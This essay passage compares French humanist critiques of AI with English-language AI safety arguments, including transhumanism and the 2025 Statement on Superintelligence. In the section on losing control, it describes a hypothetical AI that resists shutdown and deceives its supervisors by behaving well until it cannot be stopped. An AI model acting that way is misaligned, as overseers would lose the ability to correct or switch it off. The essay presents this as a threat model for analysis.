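Altman has come close to saying that humans and machines are equivalent. He once posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", borrowing a critic's phrase for a program that strings words together by probability. He also answered complaints about the energy used to train AI by saying that training a human takes twenty years of food. Torres warns that if people and language models differ only in degree, replacing humanity with AI looks no worse than one generation succeeding another.

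But the conceptual claim requires every builder to share Altman's view, and Devillers doesn't. She works on how machines interpret voices and gestures, calls herself "very pro-technology", and says the systems do extraordinary things but are "not intelligent at all". Even if she is wrong about intelligence, her position is consistent. The European Parliament's definition of AI, which the committee's chairman read out before Thibout spoke, refers to tools that reproduce human-related behaviour such as reasoning and planning, and doesn't require them to be equivalent to people. The name is also poor evidence of a philosophy, since Thibout says the mathematician John McCarthy devised "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s as a marketing phrase to attract funding.

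The argument has a second gap, because someone can accept the equivalence without being a transhumanist or wanting human beings to be altered or replaced. AFCIA itself argued from a similar view of intelligence at the hearing and still wanted AI banned.

### The defence of enhancement

Transhumanists can accept that AI doesn't depend on them and still defend their goals. Their medical case is strong. Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight implant, which sends visual data straight to the brain, could let blind patients see and eventually give them "perhaps superhuman vision". If restoring sight is good, a defender can ask why doctors should stop at average vision. Torres accepts stone tools, pacemakers and cochlear implants, and objects only to technologies that would turn people into something other than human. That objection might apply to uploading a mind, but it hardly applies to better eyesight.

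Altman and Musk's argument that merging with machines would keep humans safe is weaker, and AFCIA had already called the plan naive. Sutton wants such changes to be voluntary, but a person who accepts an implant to avoid becoming obsolete is acting under pressure. Some of that pressure comes from companies that Altman and Musk run. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped", yet he ended the same essay by calling for worldwide coordination. If governments could coordinate well enough to manage a merger of humans and machines, they might also be able to slow the development of the machines that make it seem necessary.

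## How does Sauviat's case differ from English-language arguments about AI safety?

Many of the best-known calls to slow AI development come from AI safety, the research and advocacy that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including through loss of human control. Its founding texts are in English. AFCIA expressed the main fear in these texts in 2016, when it warned that a superintelligence would dominate man. But *La nouvelle barbarie* makes a different complaint, which would apply even to a machine that stayed under human control.

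### How humans could lose control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the safety argument its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose a group of hospitals asks a very capable AI system to keep waiting lists as short as possible.

1. The system may acquire a goal nobody intended. A list gets shorter when doctors treat patients, but also when nobody registers them. Greater intelligence wouldn't correct the mistake, because a system can be very good at pursuing almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
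2. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction. More money and computers would help it shorten the lists, and it can't shorten them if the staff switch it off. Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence.
3. A system far more capable than its supervisors could succeed in resisting them, for instance by behaving well until they could no longer stop it.
4. Humans would then lose control, perhaps permanently, and might die out if the system took what they need to live.

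None of this requires the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. The second step is open to challenge, because a system with a reason to resist might not act on it. If it pursued its goals only within narrow limits, it might let the staff switch it off.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes the danger seriously but thinks a different design could avoid it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes machines that are uncertain about the human preferences they are supposed to satisfy. An attempt to switch off the hospital system would then be evidence that it had misjudged what people wanted, so it would have a reason to allow the shutdown.

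Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are much less hopeful. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and can't choose the systems' goals. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That confidence is justified only if every step of the argument is almost certain, but even a modest chance of extinction would justify great care.

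### Failure and success

The worst outcome in the safety argument is that people die or permanently lose control of their future. Sauviat and David fear passive citizens, broken human relations and a weakened democracy, harms that can happen even to people who live long and comfortable lives.

The two cases also differ over whether the harm occurs when a system fails or when it works. The hospitals wanted their patients treated, so a system that turns patients away has failed. A diagnostic program that is nearly always right gives doctors less reason to practise their own judgement, which is the passivity that Sauviat and David fear. Making the program more reliable would reduce the danger of failure but might increase the danger of passivity. Safety researchers also worry about machines that work as their users intend. Russell's book covers deliberate misuse, including lethal autonomous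 weapons, but those users intend harm, whereas the doctors and patients in Sauviat and David's case may have only good intentions.

Safety writers mainly blame an unsolved technical problem and a race in which each company fears losing to a rival. Sauviat and David believe AI contains a view of the human being, and they blame that view as well as the digital giants. The safety writers' explanation is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on anyone holding a particular philosophy.

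A technical failure might have a technical remedy, such as Russell's redesign. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect one soon, so they want an international treaty to halt work on more powerful AI and monitor the most advanced computer chips. Their treaty resembles AFCIA's proposed worldwide ban, but it addresses a problem that somebody might eventually solve. Better engineering can't remove a harm that comes from machines working well, so societies would have to limit what they hand over to machines, however good the machines become.

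### A superintelligence that obeys

Suppose safety researchers succeed completely and somebody builds an aligned superintelligence, which pursues the goals its developers and users intend and lets people switch it off. It diagnoses illnesses, judges legal cases and organises work better than any human, and everyone shares the benefits, so the plutocracy AFCIA describes never appears. This would be a success by the standards of most safety arguments.

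A perfectly reliable machine would still be objectionable on Sauviat and David's premises. The sales description of their book doesn't discuss such a machine, but its criticisms would apply. The machine's thinking would not be anyone's experience, and people would have every reason to become passive. Perfect reliability might even make things worse, because a faulty machine would at least need doctors to check it. In AFCIA's 2016 case, the fear that people would become superfluous would still apply, but the fear of domination would not.

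A safety researcher could reply that Sauviat and David are describing a badly aligned system, and that an aligned one would respect these concerns too. If doctors want to go on diagnosing and patients want a person to understand them, a machine of the kind Russell proposes should learn this and hold back.

The reply is good, but it assumes that people's preferences stay independent of the machine. A generation that had never practised judgement might not miss it, and a machine that served that generation's wishes would have no reason to bring it back. Even if the machine left some work to people, they would keep it only because the machine had predicted that they would like to, much as a parent lets a child win at draughts. Whether that matters depends on whether it is good for people to use their own judgement even when a machine's would serve everyone better. Studies of accuracy can't settle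 that question, but anyone who thinks it is good must also say how many wrong diagnoses they would accept for its sake.

Some safety writers have seen the problem. Russell also worries that people could become dependent on machines that work well and stop learning how to run their own civilisation. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology had solved all their practical problems. Both concerns would remain even if researchers solved alignment and humans kept control of AI.

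### Bostrom the transhumanist

Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, sixteen years before he published *Superintelligence*. His transhumanism is consistent with his concern about AI, since someone who hopes for a very long and greatly improved life has a lot to lose if a machine kills everyone first.

AFCIA cited Bostrom as an ally, but he wants humanity to survive the arrival of superintelligence and go on to something greater, while AFCIA wanted it never to arrive. Bostrom counts as an existential risk anything that would permanently and drastically reduce the potential of intelligent life. A permanent worldwide ban on AI might qualify, so he could regard AFCIA's complete success as a catastrophe.

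Yudkowsky and Soares also fear AI but support human enhancement. They favour research into making people more intelligent, hoping that smarter humans could solve the alignment problem. AFCIA's objection that changing a person's intelligence also changes their personality would apply even though this plan is meant to keep humans in control.

A safety researcher can also be a transhumanist, so the debate doesn't divide simply into transhumanists and defenders of humanity. A researcher's transhumanism indicates what future they hope for, but not whether they are right that a superintelligence would be hard to control.

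### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

AFCIA's demands come closest to those of the safety movement in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that nobody should lift before there is:

1. "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and
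2. "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions must hold. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The online copy of its launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists supporters as different as Russell, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti.

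The ban AFCIA demanded covered all AI research, and the demands the French rapporteurs quote include no condition for lifting it. The signatories are asking for much less. Several of them want better AI tools for medicine and science, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants such tools developed "rapidly". These tools would include accurate diagnostic programs, the sort of machine that Sauviat and David object to. According to the book's sales description, Sauviat also makes a milder demand, for a public debate about AI's consequences. A signatory could easily accept that, since nobody could show strong public support for superintelligence without a debate.

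The second condition also allows for Sauviat's reasons, since voters could believe the scientists' assurances and still refuse a superintelligence because they didn't want to become superfluous. The institute's listed concerns include lost dignity and economic obsolescence as well as extinction. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, objects to AI "designed to replace people", and Robinson fears for "the very foundations of our common humanity", phrases AFCIA could have used. But if the public agreed, the prohibition would end, while Sauviat and David's objection to human–machine equivalence would remain.

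What the signatories have agreed to is also unclear. Russell told Hardin that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The French law firm DDG, however, takes the word "prohibition" to imply a binding legal ban. DDG's *The “Statement on Superintelligence” by the Future of Life Institute (October 2025)* (2025) also notes that the text does not specify who would decide when the conditions are met. The firm suggests an independent scientific body, public approval through a citizen consultation or a legislative mandate, and controls on the computing power used to train the largest systems.

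The institute's own poll shows why someone has to judge whether the second condition is met. In it, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the 95% may include people who want a regulated race or have no opinion.

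### French and English-speaking critics

French writers also disagree with each other about AI safety. In 2024 the report of the French government's Commission de l’intelligence artificielle included a section headed "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" In a counter-report, French critics argued against the commission by citing the danger of losing control of AI, the same concern that Bostrom and Russell raise. The commission had already raised the question, so the dispute was about its answer.

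Some of the sharpest critics of Silicon Valley's beliefs write in English. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race for general AI to a group of related ideologies that includes transhumanism. They connect these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics, as Testart did in his quarrel with Alexandre, and count much of the safety movement as part of the same group. They also object that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and they prefer systems built for a defined task. This is a good objection to laboratories that promise a safe general intelligence. AFCIA went further than Gebru and Torres, since its ban would have covered even a well-tested tumour detector.

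Sauviat's closest French counterpart is the philosopher Éric Sadin, whose book on AI, *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle* (2018), is subtitled "anatomy of a radical antihumanism". Labourdette's survey of the French debate, *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences* (2026), groups it with the book Sauviat and David published a year later, which, in Labourdette's summary, traces AI to a civilisational project they consider antihumanist. Labourdette also points out that Sadin's title echoes one by Jacques Ellul, whose theory of technology AFCIA had used at the hearing. He finds Sadin "excessively dark" but thinks the phenomena Sadin describes are real.

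Sadin found a new example in ChatGPT. His latest book, *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), argues, according to its publisher's outline, that generative AI takes over our most basic faculties, above all the making of language, and replaces language with a standardised statistical "pseudo-language". Libération (2025) reports that some people see him as a prophet of doom and others as a clear-sighted whistleblower. He calls regulation a "great illusion" and wants "a Luddism for our time", after the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s. AFCIA had more faith in law, since it wanted legislators to impose its ban.

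Sadin and Sauviat can object that safety researchers ask how to build a superintelligence safely before anyone has agreed to have one. The signatories' demand for public support partly answers this objection. The safety researchers' best reply is that people must be alive to exercise human judgement. They can also argue that a campaign against every use of AI puts effort into opposing harmless programs and drives away people who would oppose the dangerous ones.

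A third French position, that of the Hiatus coalition, starts from politics. Hiatus brought together trade unions, human rights lawyers, environmentalists, digital rights groups and others before the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Its manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), criticizes AI for using water, energy and raw materials, exploiting workers in poorer countries, and worsening discrimination, and argues that it strips workers of their skills, from farming to the arts. The English version, in La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World*, demands "democratic control over this technology and a drastic limitation of its uses". The coalition accepts that some applications may serve the public, so it doesn't call for a total ban, as AFCIA does. Like Sauviat, it refuses to treat the spread of AI as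 inevitable.

Hiatus never mentions superintelligence. Its members could tell safety researchers that warnings about a future machine draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, and Prévost would add that such warnings help to sell the product. They could tell Sauviat that an argument about "Man", or humanity as a whole, can hide the particular people who label data for low wages or lose a benefit because of a biased program.

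Safety researchers have a strong reply, because limits on how people use AI would come too late if a system became dangerous during training. Sauviat and David could ask what Hiatus would say about an AI system that ran on clean power, treated everyone fairly and relied on well-paid workers. The manifesto partly answers this by warning that handing health care and education to AI could have major "anthropological" consequences, which cleaner electricity wouldn't prevent.
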